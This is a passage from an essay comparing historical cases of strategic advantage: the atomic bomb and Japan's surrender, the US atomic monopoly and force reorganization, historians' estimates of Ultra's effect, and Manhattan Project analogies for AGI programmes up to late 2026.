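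## Japan's surrender, the atomic monopoly and reorganized forces, 1945 to 1960

Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union attacked Japan in the same week and the American blockade was already wrecking its economy. They agree more that over the next four years, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it gained less from them than some of its leaders had expected. American forces reorganized around the bomb mostly after that monopoly ended.

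### From Hiroshima to the emperor's broadcast

Japan's government could normally surrender only if all six members of its Supreme War Council agreed. The members were Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, and the ministers and chiefs of staff of the army and navy. They hoped that the still-neutral Soviet Union would mediate a peace on better terms than the Allies had offered in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July. The times below come mainly from an official American study, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), and from Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*.

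- 7 August: President Harry Truman's announcement that the bomb was atomic reached Tokyo at about 1 a.m. The army told the cabinet that it wanted to investigate first. At 3.40 p.m. Togo cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer about mediation.
- 8 August: At noon Tokyo learned that the Soviet foreign minister would see the ambassador that night. Togo met Emperor Hirohito at 4.40 p.m. to discuss ending the war.
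- 9 August: The Soviet Union had declared war instead of offering to mediate, and its troops invaded Manchuria in the early hours. The Council met that morning, and news of the Nagasaki bomb arrived during the meeting. Three members would accept the Potsdam terms if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and escape occupation.
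- 10 August: At a conference that had begun just before midnight, Suzuki asked the emperor to decide. He chose to surrender on the single condition.
- 12 to 14 August: The American reply placed the emperor under the authority of an Allied commander. The army minister and both chiefs of staff objected, and the emperor overruled them.
- 15 August: Army officers had attempted a coup overnight and failed. The emperor's announcement went out by radio.

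### The case for the bombs

The diplomatic historian Sadao Asada relies heavily on the emperor's meeting with Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet attack. According to Togo's later account, the emperor told him that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. In a published exchange of letters, *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, Asada argued that Hirohito had enough scientific training to understand the bomb, and that only the emperor's decision made the military leaders accept surrender.

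Richard Frank reaches a similar conclusion in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009). On 10 August the emperor spoke of the situation inside Japan, the poor preparations against an invasion, and the destruction from atomic and conventional bombing. Frank found no source, not even a minor official's diary, in which the emperor mentioned the Soviet Union that night. His radio broadcast also mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet attack.

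The emperor's surrender broadcast mentioned the atomic bomb but not the Soviet attack. His message to the armed forces two days later did the opposite. Frank attributes the difference to the audience. Commanders overseas might refuse to surrender, and two of the three main overseas commands at first said they would. The Soviet army threatened them directly, while the bomb did not. In Frank's view, the bombs moved the emperor to surrender, and the Soviet attack then helped make the army obey him.

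The bombs also undermined Japan's strategy. Its leaders had planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that the United States would negotiate, which could not work if the Americans didn't need to land. Suzuki told American interrogators in December 1945 that after the bomb, the Council no longer expected a landing.

American leaders could follow this strategy in decrypts, which showed Japanese troops gathering exactly where the Americans planned to land in November, until the defenders were about as numerous as the attackers. On 7 August General George Marshall asked General Douglas MacArthur whether the landing still made sense. MacArthur, who had often ignored decrypts that didn't suit him, replied that he didn't believe the intelligence. Diplomatic decrypts showed that on 21 July Togo had rejected his ambassador's advice to surrender on the condition that Japan keep the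 imperial house. Frank takes this as proof that an American promise to keep the emperor would not have ended the war before Hiroshima.

### The case for Soviet entry

*The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa 2007) argues instead that when the emperor spoke of "ending the war" on 8 August, he probably meant ending it with Soviet help. Togo's cable to Moscow the day before shows that Togo was still counting on mediation. The emperor's official annals, published in 2014, strengthened this reading. An older record had placed the meeting in the morning, but the annals put it at 4.40 p.m., more than four hours after the news from Moscow. Chijiwa thinks this news was probably the reason for the meeting.

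Hasegawa also points out that the Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima but met within hours of the Soviet attack. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, later said that Soviet entry did more than the bombs to hasten surrender. On 13 August Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviets would take Manchuria, Korea and Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Hasegawa concludes that the attack ended any hope of mediation and made a quick surrender to the United States the best way to save the throne. American leaders had expected something similar. According to *Learning from Truman's Decision*, an account of the American deliberations, Marshall told Truman that Soviet entry might be the decisive push.

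The three-day gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tokyo needed about two days to confirm what had hit Hiroshima, and on the 8th Suzuki had already asked for a meeting the next morning. Toyoda's statement is less reliable because he made it years later. But Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser and the best-known witness for the other side, is no more reliable. He said the bombs alone could have ended the war, but he had championed the appeal to Moscow and, as Chijiwa notes, had reason to play down its failure while the emperor's future was still uncertain.

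### How much time the bombs saved

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey gave neither event much credit. It interviewed more than 700 Japanese officials and found that the bombs "changed no votes" on the Council, although they hastened the surrender. It judged that Japan would certainly have surrendered by 31 December 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the bombs, Soviet entry or a plan to invade. Its main evidence was that the emperor and several ministers had wanted peace since the spring.

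This is the weakest of the three accounts. Wanting peace is different from accepting the enemy's terms, and Frank found no proposal for surrender from any of Japan's top leaders before Hiroshima. *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* (Bernstein, 2023) stresses that surrender is a political act, which leaders can delay long after defeat is obvious. According to the US Army Heritage and Education Center, the Survey's summary volumes were also written by those most committed to the view that airpower was decisive, and their claims sometimes went beyond the detailed reports.

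The accounts imply very different values for the bomb:

- If the bombs were decisive, they may have saved more than a year. In July the Allied chiefs of staff were planning for organized resistance to last until November 1946.
- Hasegawa believes that Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before 1 November, while the bombs alone would not have. On this view the bombs saved perhaps 11 weeks, and they needed the help of about one and a half million Soviet soldiers.
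- The Survey's dates imply a saving of about 11 weeks, or 20 at most.

Even 11 weeks mattered a great deal to people under Japanese occupation. Frank estimates that 100,000 to 150,000 people were dying each month in China alone, or roughly 260,000 to 390,000 over that time. Bernstein cites an estimate for Asia of about 100,000 a week, or more than a million over the same period. The figures are too far apart to treat either as precise.

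On any of these accounts, the bomb probably gave a strategic advantage, but it shortened a war the United States was already winning. Bernstein thinks that softer surrender terms and Soviet entry, along with continued blockade and bombing, might well have ended the war before November.

The bomb's effect in August also depended on Japan not knowing how many the United States had. After Nagasaki the United States had no third bomb ready, and General Leslie Groves expected the next one only after about 17 August. Toyoda guessed correctly that the Americans couldn't drop many in quick succession. But the army minister, Korechika Anami, told colleagues that the Americans might have more than a hundred, and a captured American pilot had said that Tokyo was next.

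### How few bombs there were

The real number stayed small for years, as declassified American figures show. The Soviet figures are later estimates.

| Year | American bombs and warheads | Soviet bombs and warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |

Many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, and engineers shut down one of the three Hanford reactors in 1946 because radiation was damaging its graphite. Production rose after tests in spring 1948 proved designs that used plutonium more efficiently.

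The historian David Rosenberg, who brought much of this to light in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) and *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), showed that the United States could have done even less than these numbers suggest. The bombs were kept in pieces, and in April 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it had none assembled. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together, and its batteries soon needed recharging. Loading it still required a pit and a hoist, as on Tinian. In mid-1948 only about 30 B-29s could carry atomic bombs, all of them in the 509th, the group that had bombed Hiroshima.

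Military planners wanted far more than this. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces estimated that a war against the Soviet Union would require at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. A May 1948 plan assigned 50 bombs to 20 Soviet cities, enough to use up the stockpile. By the end of that year the next plan, Trojan, assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities. Few of the planners knew how many bombs existed, because the number was one of the government's most closely guarded secrets.

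In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the American war plan Trojan would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent if every bomb reached its target. It expected that this would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Japan in 1945 had already lost its navy, its imports and control of its skies. The Soviet Union had lost none of its ability to fight on land, so the same weapon would have achieved much less against it.

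### What the monopoly bought

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. But at a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. That December Byrnes agreed to accept the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria after minor changes. Communists took full control of Poland in 1947 and Czechoslovakia in 1948, while only the United States had atomic bombs.

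Stalin took a larger risk in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. More than two million people lived there, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent 60 B-29s to Britain in July. Newspapers called them atomic bombers, but none could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin may have known this, since Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington with access to some atomic secrets, was a Soviet spy.

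Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949, after the Western allies had shown they could supply the city by air. They delivered about 2.3 million tons, mostly coal and food. The American atomic bomb may explain why Soviet fighters never shot down the transport aircraft, but Stalin could also have held back because his country was exhausted and he wanted no war of any kind.

Winston Churchill thought the bomb had done far more, saying in a March 1949 speech that without it Europe would already have become communist and London would have been bombarded. But historians have found no Soviet plan from those years to conquer Western Europe. Stalin did order preparations for a landing on Hokkaido in August 1945, and called it off after Truman refused to let him occupy part of the island. Frank attributes the cancellation to Truman's firmness and Japanese resistance further north. The bomb may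 also have helped, but nobody can show that it did.

Better evidence comes from what happened after the monopoly ended. In the spring of 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, which he had rejected a year earlier. According to a Soviet account of his talks with the North Korean leader, he said that the Soviet bomb had made the Americans less inclined to interfere. He had other reasons, including the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea, but his remark suggests that the monopoly had restrained him somewhat.

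David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the American bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened. That fits Soviet conduct in both London and Berlin. The monopoly also gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the treaty that created NATO in April 1949, even though it had cut its forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. This increased its bargaining power with its allies, but it got very little from the Soviet Union that Stalin wanted to keep.

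### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific a few days later. On 20 September, while scientists were confirming what the dust meant, the CIA issued an estimate that a Soviet bomb would probably come in mid-1953 and could not come before mid-1950.

The Soviet device was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of that design in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he began spying, had independently described implosion to the Soviets. Soviet scientists used these reports to choose promising methods and to check their own results.

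Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Spies couldn't have saved much more time, because the slowest part of the work was industrial. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, purify it, build a reactor in the Urals and extract plutonium from the fuel. The project employed several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners. In 1945 Soviet teams also found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and one of the bomb's designers thought this saved about a year.

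The Soviet Union could learn the most important information without spies. Hiroshima had shown everyone that an atomic bomb would work, and the Smyth Report outlined the methods. Stalin therefore knew that a bomb could be built when he ordered a huge programme in August 1945, a certainty German officials had lacked in 1942.

Codebreaking exposed Fuchs, but far too late. A Soviet office had printed some pages of key twice, although each page was meant for only one message. American codebreakers exploited the repeats, much as John Tiltman had exploited two Lorenz messages enciphered with the same key stream. In 1949 the Americans' partial decrypts pointed to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950.

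The United States still had a large advantage after it lost its atomic monopoly. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps five. It also had bases within range of Soviet cities, whereas Soviet bombers could reach most of America only on one-way flights. If a state loses a monopoly but keeps producing faster than its rival, its military lead can keep growing for some time.

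### Strategic Air Command and the New Look

The Air Force had created Strategic Air Command in March 1946 to run its long-range bombers, but for two years the command was not ready to fight an atomic war. Curtis LeMay took over in October 1948. In January 1949 he ordered his crews to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude, using radar. No crew completed the mission as planned. Many aircraft turned back with mechanical faults, and many of the simulated bombs missed by a mile or more.

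LeMay brought in experienced officers and set standard procedures for every job. He raised bomber groups to standard one at a time, beginning with the 509th. He made crews rehearse attacks on their wartime targets, tested them without warning and promoted the best on the spot. The command also acquired tanker aircraft to refuel its bombers in flight, a chain of overseas bases and its own intelligence and planning staffs.

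Most of the money for Strategic Air Command's expansion came after June 1950, because the Korean War more than tripled American defence spending. The command grew from about 52,000 people at the end of 1948 to about 267,000 in 1960. By 1959 it had roughly 1,850 jet bombers, and from 1960 it kept a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. This was force transformation, and it took about ten years, even though Ding and Dafoe class fission as a narrow technology and the Air Force was eager to have it.

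President Dwight Eisenhower extended the change to the whole defence budget in 1953 with a policy called the New Look. He thought the Soviet Union could ruin the United States by making it pay for large armies indefinitely. Nuclear weapons were cheaper, so he planned to cut ground forces and rely on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Army spending fell from about $16 billion in the 1953 financial year to about $9 billion two years later, partly because the Korean War had ended. The Air Force received nearly half of the defence budget.

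All this strengthened deterrence, but it didn't give the United States much more power over events in Eastern Europe. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States had more than 3,000 nuclear weapons, but Eisenhower didn't intervene.

### The Pentomic Army

The New Look left the US Army short of money and of a clear purpose. Its chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, responded by redesigning its divisions for nuclear war. A concentrated force would make an easy target for an atomic bomb, so units had to spread out, survive on their own, and come together briefly to attack. The Army replaced each infantry division's three regiments with five "battle groups" of about 1,400 men each, and cut the division from about 17,000 men to under 14,000. The divisions also received nuclear-capable rockets and artillery. The new design's name, "Pentomic", combined the five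 groups with the atom, and Taylor admitted that he had wanted a name with some advertising appeal.

The historian Andrew Bacevich, in *The Pentomic Era* (1986), shows that competition for money, as well as ideas about the battlefield, influenced the design of the Army's pentomic divisions. An army that looked ready for atomic war had a better claim on Eisenhower's budget.

The new divisions converted from 1957, and their weaknesses soon became obvious:

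- The Army had removed the battalion, the level of command between company and regiment. A colonel now had to direct five rifle companies himself, spread over a wide area, with radios that weren't good enough. A division commander had the same difficulty with five battle groups.
- Scattered units needed armoured carriers and helicopters to gather quickly, and the Army had too few of either.
- The battle groups were too small to keep fighting after heavy losses, and the division had lost much of the strength it needed for an ordinary war.
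- Exercises suggested that a nuclear battle would destroy the country the army was defending. In a 1955 NATO air exercise, Carte Blanche, umpires counted 335 simulated atomic bombs and estimated that 1.7 million Germans would have died.

President John F. Kennedy wanted forces that could also fight without nuclear weapons. In 1961 he approved a new kind of division with three brigades, each able to command a varying number of battalions. The Army began converting to it the next year.

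Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, uses the episode to argue against reorganizing the US military around AI too soon. He writes that the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions in the meantime. He is right about readiness, but the change took nearly a decade only if that includes the early studies and the conversion back. The divisions kept the Pentomic form for about five years. After abandoning the battle groups, the United States still kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe for decades, held by divisions that could also fight a conventional war.

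LeMay's crews at Strategic Air Command, which lasted until 1992, could practise most of their mission by flying to an American city at night, making a radar bombing run and measuring how far they had missed. Taylor's divisions could practise spreading out and regrouping, but they could not learn from exercises whether soldiers would go on fighting after the first atomic explosions.

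## How historians have judged codebreaking since 1974

Historians could argue about the atomic bomb from 1945, but most knew nothing about Ultra until 1974. A Congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor revealed soon after the war that the Americans had read Japanese diplomatic messages. The British and American governments kept their work on Enigma and Lorenz secret for almost thirty more years.

### The secret and its cover stories

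Even classified reports usually couldn't mention Ultra, as Deutsch explains in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* (1978), because many of the intelligence officers who would read them didn't know about it. Most of the official historians of the British campaigns didn't know either. According to Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* (1977), officials kept the secret after the war because they feared that Germany would use Ultra as an excuse for its defeat, that Moscow would complain about not having been told, and that the Soviets would improve their ciphers.

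Historians of the war therefore recorded Ultra's achievements but credited them to other causes. Hinsley gave an example in a talk at Cambridge in October 1993. Before attacking a supply ship in the Mediterranean, the British arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight it and send a signal that the enemy would overhear. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there and a large reconnaissance force on Malta. It actually had 25 submarines there and three reconnaissance aircraft on Malta. Deutsch thought historians had often relied on such cover stories without knowing it. Their accounts are hard to correct now because a sighting could both serve as a cover story and help the British find the ship.

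Frederick Winterbotham, who had organized the liaison units that took Ultra to commanders, ended the secrecy with *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had passed the German spy's documents to the Poles, had published much of the Enigma story a year earlier, but in French, and few British or American readers noticed. Winterbotham wrote from memory and made many mistakes. For instance, he wrote that the codebreaking before Midway was possible because the Japanese navy used Enigma machines, which it never did. Louis Tordella, a long-serving deputy director of the NSA, listed this and other mistakes in a secret review. He found it "most helpful" that the book was so bad, because an accurate one would have told foreign governments more.

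Britain began releasing the decrypts in October 1977, and the first volume of Hinsley's official history appeared in 1979. Historians could now check the early claims. In 1977 Deutsch had thought that Ultra might have helped decide the Battle of Britain, but he called this view tentative until the documents were available. Hinsley, who had seen the documents, found no substance in the claim. The official history also answered Anthony Cave Brown's claim that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry to protect the secret. Campbell calls the Coventry claim possibly the most notorious of the early conspiracy stories.

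Liaison officers normally destroyed a decrypt after showing it to a commander, so the files of armies and army groups contain no Ultra. Historians can usually establish what a headquarters received and when, but they often find it much harder to tell how much a decrypt influenced a decision. Hinsley's official history is also very impersonal. Noel Annan complained in the London Review of Books in 1985 that it left out fierce disputes among the intelligence staffs in London.

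### Hinsley's estimate

Hinsley rejected the claim that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union then survived the German invasion with none that he knew of. He thought Germany was bound to lose eventually once the United States had joined them in December.

He argued instead that Ultra shortened the war. To estimate by how much, he imagined the war without it, in these steps:

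1. Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942, after his victory at Gazala, and Malta falls too.
2. If the Allies keep fighting in the Mediterranean, they need at least another year to conquer North Africa. They finish in the summer of 1944 or later, when they actually finished in May 1943, and have to postpone the invasion of France.
3. If they give up on the Mediterranean and prepare to invade France directly, the U-boats hold them back. They defeat the U-boats eventually, but not in time for an invasion in 1944.
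4. In 1945 a landing would be harder. Germany would have finished its coastal defences and would have more tanks in France, new types of submarine, jet aircraft and a full-scale V-weapon campaign against Britain. The Allies therefore wait until 1946 or later.
5. The advance from the beaches into Germany then takes longer than the eleven months it took in 1944 and 1945.

In his 1993 talk, Hinsley concluded that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. The lower figure follows from his argument, since a landing in June 1946 and an advance as fast as the real one would have ended the war in about May 1947, two years later than it did. A four-year delay would require a much later landing or a campaign about three times as long.

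The higher figure was also less carefully considered than its fame suggests. Hinsley's published lecture of 1992 makes the same argument without giving a total. A letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, published in part as *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, points out that he gave the 1993 talk to a general audience and didn't know the journal would print it. The letter also corrects his claim that Britain caught every German spy by reading the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, German military intelligence. Spies began arriving in September 1940, but Bletchley didn't read those messages until 25 December 1941.

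Hinsley gave his friends a lower estimate. According to Langhorne's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* (2017), he called Ultra a "war-shortener" and thought the war would certainly have lasted one more year without it, and perhaps two.

### Testing the steps

Britain could plausibly have lost Egypt, because the two armies were almost evenly matched in the summer of 1942. It is less certain that Malta would have fallen, since the island's main relief convoy that August came from Gibraltar, at the other end of the Mediterranean from Egypt.

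But losing Egypt would have delayed the invasion of France only if the Allies had insisted on clearing the Mediterranean first. American leaders had always wanted to go straight to France, as Hinsley himself says. His estimate therefore depends mostly on the U-boats and on the difficulty of a later landing.

Decrypts probably cut the chance that U-boats would find a convoy by half or more. Losing them would also have helped the German codebreakers, because the Allies used decrypts to prove that Germany was reading their convoy cipher. But in 1943 Allied shipyards built several times the tonnage that the Allies lost, so even twice the losses would have left a surplus. The aircraft, radar and escort groups that defeated the U-boats that spring would also have arrived without Ultra, and even Jürgen Rohwer estimated that its absence would have delayed the U-boats' defeat by only months. That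 could still have delayed the landing in France by most of a year, because the Allies needed summer weather to cross the Channel. This evidence supports a landing in the spring of 1945 better than one in 1946.

Hinsley moves his date from 1945 to 1946 partly because of weapons that did Germany little good in practice, such as the V-2. His better argument is that the Normandy landings owed much to intelligence. Campbell and Deutsch both stress the deception plan. Britain had turned captured German spies into double agents, who reported that an invented army was preparing to land near Calais. Decrypts showed whether the Germans believed these reports, and a large German force waited north of the Seine for weeks after the real landing. Without decrypts, the Allies could still have sent the false reports but would have known much less about whether they were working.

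Hinsley's estimate also leaves out the Soviet army, which by the end of January 1945 was about forty miles from Berlin. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley asked whether the Soviets would have defeated Germany while the western Allies waited, and said nobody could answer. But his estimate of two to four years holds only if they would not have. Germany had 58 divisions in the west in June 1944 and could have sent some of them east, though not all while an invasion still threatened. This would have slowed the Soviets, but it probably could not have held them off until 1947. If the Soviets had reached the Rhine before the western Allies, Ultra's main effect would have been on who occupied western Germany.

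The atomic bomb is a bigger problem for Hinsley's counterfactual. When someone in the Cambridge audience asked about it, he replied that proper counterfactual history couldn't really take it into account, though he thought the chances of its being dropped on Germany were "quite high". His reason for excluding it is weak, because the Manhattan Project didn't depend on Ultra. Without Ultra, the bomb would still have been ready in August 1945. Ignoring it means assuming that the Allies would not have used it or that it would have made no difference.

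By Hinsley's lower figure, Germany would have fought on until May 1947, 21 months after the first atomic bombs were ready. In August 1945 American officers expected about three more bombs a month that autumn, a rate that would have given them roughly sixty by May 1947. One or two might not have ended the war, because Hitler refused to surrender even with Soviet troops in Berlin. American bombers would also have needed a strong escort over Germany, unlike the *Enola Gay* over Japan. But Germany could probably not have withstood dozens of atomic bombs and the Soviet army until 1947, and almost certainly not until 1949.

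Ultra therefore seems more likely to have shortened the war by between several months and about a year than by two to four years. In 1988 Campbell, citing Rohwer, estimated that it did so by "many months, arguably by a year and more". If the atomic bomb would otherwise have ended the war in the autumn of 1945, Ultra shortened it by only a few months, but also spared German cities from atomic attack.

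### Keegan's objection

The military historian John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that good intelligence is not necessarily the way to win. He concluded that "ultimately, it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts" (quoted in Warner's review of the book). His main examples include Crete, which fell although the defenders had the German plan, and Midway, where American dive bombers found the Japanese carriers partly by luck. According to Carr's *Only one factor among many* (2003), Keegan thought the United States would have won the Pacific war anyway and that Midway only shortened it.

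Hinsley could have accepted most of this. Warner, a historian for the American intelligence agencies, couldn't think of any working historian of intelligence who disagreed with Keegan's main point. David Kahn, the best-known historian of codebreaking, had said in 1976 that the Allies would have won even if their intelligence had been the worst and Germany's the best. Keegan allowed that intelligence may usually be necessary for victory, though not sufficient.

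A review from the Hoover Institution objects to Keegan's method. Any battle has many causes, so a historian who lists them all can always call intelligence just one among many. The reviewer adds that some of Keegan's examples support the opposite conclusion. In the American Civil War, Stonewall Jackson held off a stronger army for as long as he knew the ground better than his opponents.

Keegan also argued that enemies will find each other "if they really do seek battle". His argument doesn't cover evasive routing, one of Ultra's greatest successes. The convoys of 1941 were trying to avoid battle, and the U-boats hunting them often failed to find them.

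### Ferris's authorized history

John Ferris, a historian at the University of Calgary, published *Behind the Enigma*, the authorized history of GCHQ, in 2020. GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley, gave him wide access to its secret files. He told the BBC in *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that "Bletchley is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". In a CNN interview that MyJoyOnline reprinted, he said that Bletchley made victory easier and brought it forward by several months, and that anything more was "just unrealistic". He didn't explain in either interview how he reached that estimate.

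Ferris thinks a "cult of Bletchley" grew up because the British increasingly see 1940 as the moment when modern Britain began. When details of the codebreaking came out, they seemed to explain how the country had won. Like Keegan, he says intelligence never wins a war without force, but he doesn't think it is always secondary. He told the BBC that Britain probably couldn't have won the Falklands War of 1982 without GCHQ, which let British commanders know Argentine orders within hours.

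His book also changed how specialists see Bletchley as an organization. Jessica Garrett-Harsch, an NSA historian who reviewed it for a CIA journal in March 2021, found much familiar material in the wartime chapters. But she thought they added to what was known by covering Bletchley's struggles with the ministries and the difficulty of managing brilliant, independent people.

Max Hastings is sceptical too, and according to Lobster he doubts that Bletchley shortened the war by as much as two years. Mal Warwick on Books reports his estimate that perhaps one-thousandth of 1 per cent of the secret material the warring countries gathered helped to change the outcome of a battle. That would be about three of the 324,000 German naval decrypts, and rerouting a single convoy could take that many. His point that nearly all intelligence is routine is more useful than the figure. He still names four strategically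 important cases where intelligence changed the outcome: the Atlantic, Midway, Kursk and the deception before Normandy.

### Where the historians disagree

Hinsley and Ferris disagree about how far ahead of the Germans the British were. Hinsley said in 1993 that the Germans were "completely outclassed", apart from their success with the convoy cipher and the American attaché's messages from Cairo. Ferris says that Germany had the advantage early in the war because British communications were so insecure. According to *Open Secrets*, History Today's review of his book, he also considers Bletchley's reading of German messages patchy.

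The record supports Ferris's view for the period up to about the middle of 1943. Bletchley couldn't read the Atlantic U-boats' key for ten months of 1942, and Deutsch considered the two sides almost equal in Atlantic radio intelligence until the spring of 1943. The Germans also read the convoy cipher until June 1943, through the worst of the convoy battles, and not just until the end of 1942, as Hinsley said in his talk. Hinsley's description is much closer to the truth from then on.

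Otherwise they differ mainly about what would have happened without Ultra:

| Source | Time saved in Europe |
|---|---|
| Hinsley, 1993 talk | At least two years, probably four |
| Hinsley, as Langhorne reports | Certainly one year, perhaps two |
| Campbell, 1988 | Many months, arguably more than a year |
| Ferris, 2020 | Several months |

None of these historians thinks Germany would have won. The BBC reports that the official history said the outcome would have been uncertain without Bletchley, but Hinsley said the opposite in both lectures. The estimates differ because the historians assume different things about how quickly the Allies would have found other ways to beat the U-boats and invade France.

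Even several months would count as a strategic advantage. Campbell believes that the time saved spared hundreds of thousands of lives on both sides.

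## The Manhattan Project as a model for AGI, 2024 to 2026

Some people use the Manhattan Project as a model for organizing AGI development, with one heavily funded government programme under tight security. Others use the comparison to predict that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive military advantage.

Either comparison could be right without the other. A huge government AGI programme could produce nothing decisive, and a private company could build something decisive without any government programme. Some proposals rely only on the organizational comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, which aims partly to slow the arms race, proposes that the heads of the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety measures and help build secure data centres for the government.

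### From Aschenbrenner to "Manhattan Project 2"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made both comparisons in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have "some form of government AGI project". Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't expect the government to nationalize the companies, and thought they might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

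Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project was security. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. He thought no private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies. He also thought that no chief executive should control the world's most powerful weapon, and that competing companies would neglect safety. He was confident that start-ups would manage the safety problems worse than a government would, but not that a government would manage them well.

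Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of the comparison, predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would follow soon after AGI. He expected that a lead of a few months could then decide a war, that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that the United States would have to "completely reshape" its forces within years. Strategic Air Command took about ten years to reorganize around the bomb. To meet Aschenbrenner's schedule, superintelligence would have to speed up manufacturing and training as well as weapons design. He also mentions superhuman hacking, which might need much less reorganization.

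In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, where wartime plants had separated uranium, and called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Private companies were already funding their own efforts in that race.

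### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). Officials also compared the mission with the Apollo programme, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

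Genesis aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade, not to build AGI. In October 2026 the Department of Energy, which leads it, gave $159 million to twelve projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a detailed simulation of a fusion machine, a larger database of RNA structures, microchips that can survive in space and a system for running particle accelerators.

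The title is misleading because the official vocabulary changed. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The department's "Super Intelligence" is what most people still call AI, and is unrelated to Aschenbrenner's forecast.

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had its first supercomputer and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Energy Department's fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Companies and other partners had promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to models. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*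 (2026).

Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting it. He also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

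General Leslie Groves's project had the highest priority of any wartime project, and the administration hid its budget from Congress. Gil, by contrast, says he has "no bigger priority" in his life than Congress. By early December 2026 the United States had announced nothing like the project Aschenbrenner predicted, though his forecast runs for another two years.

### Would rivals allow it?

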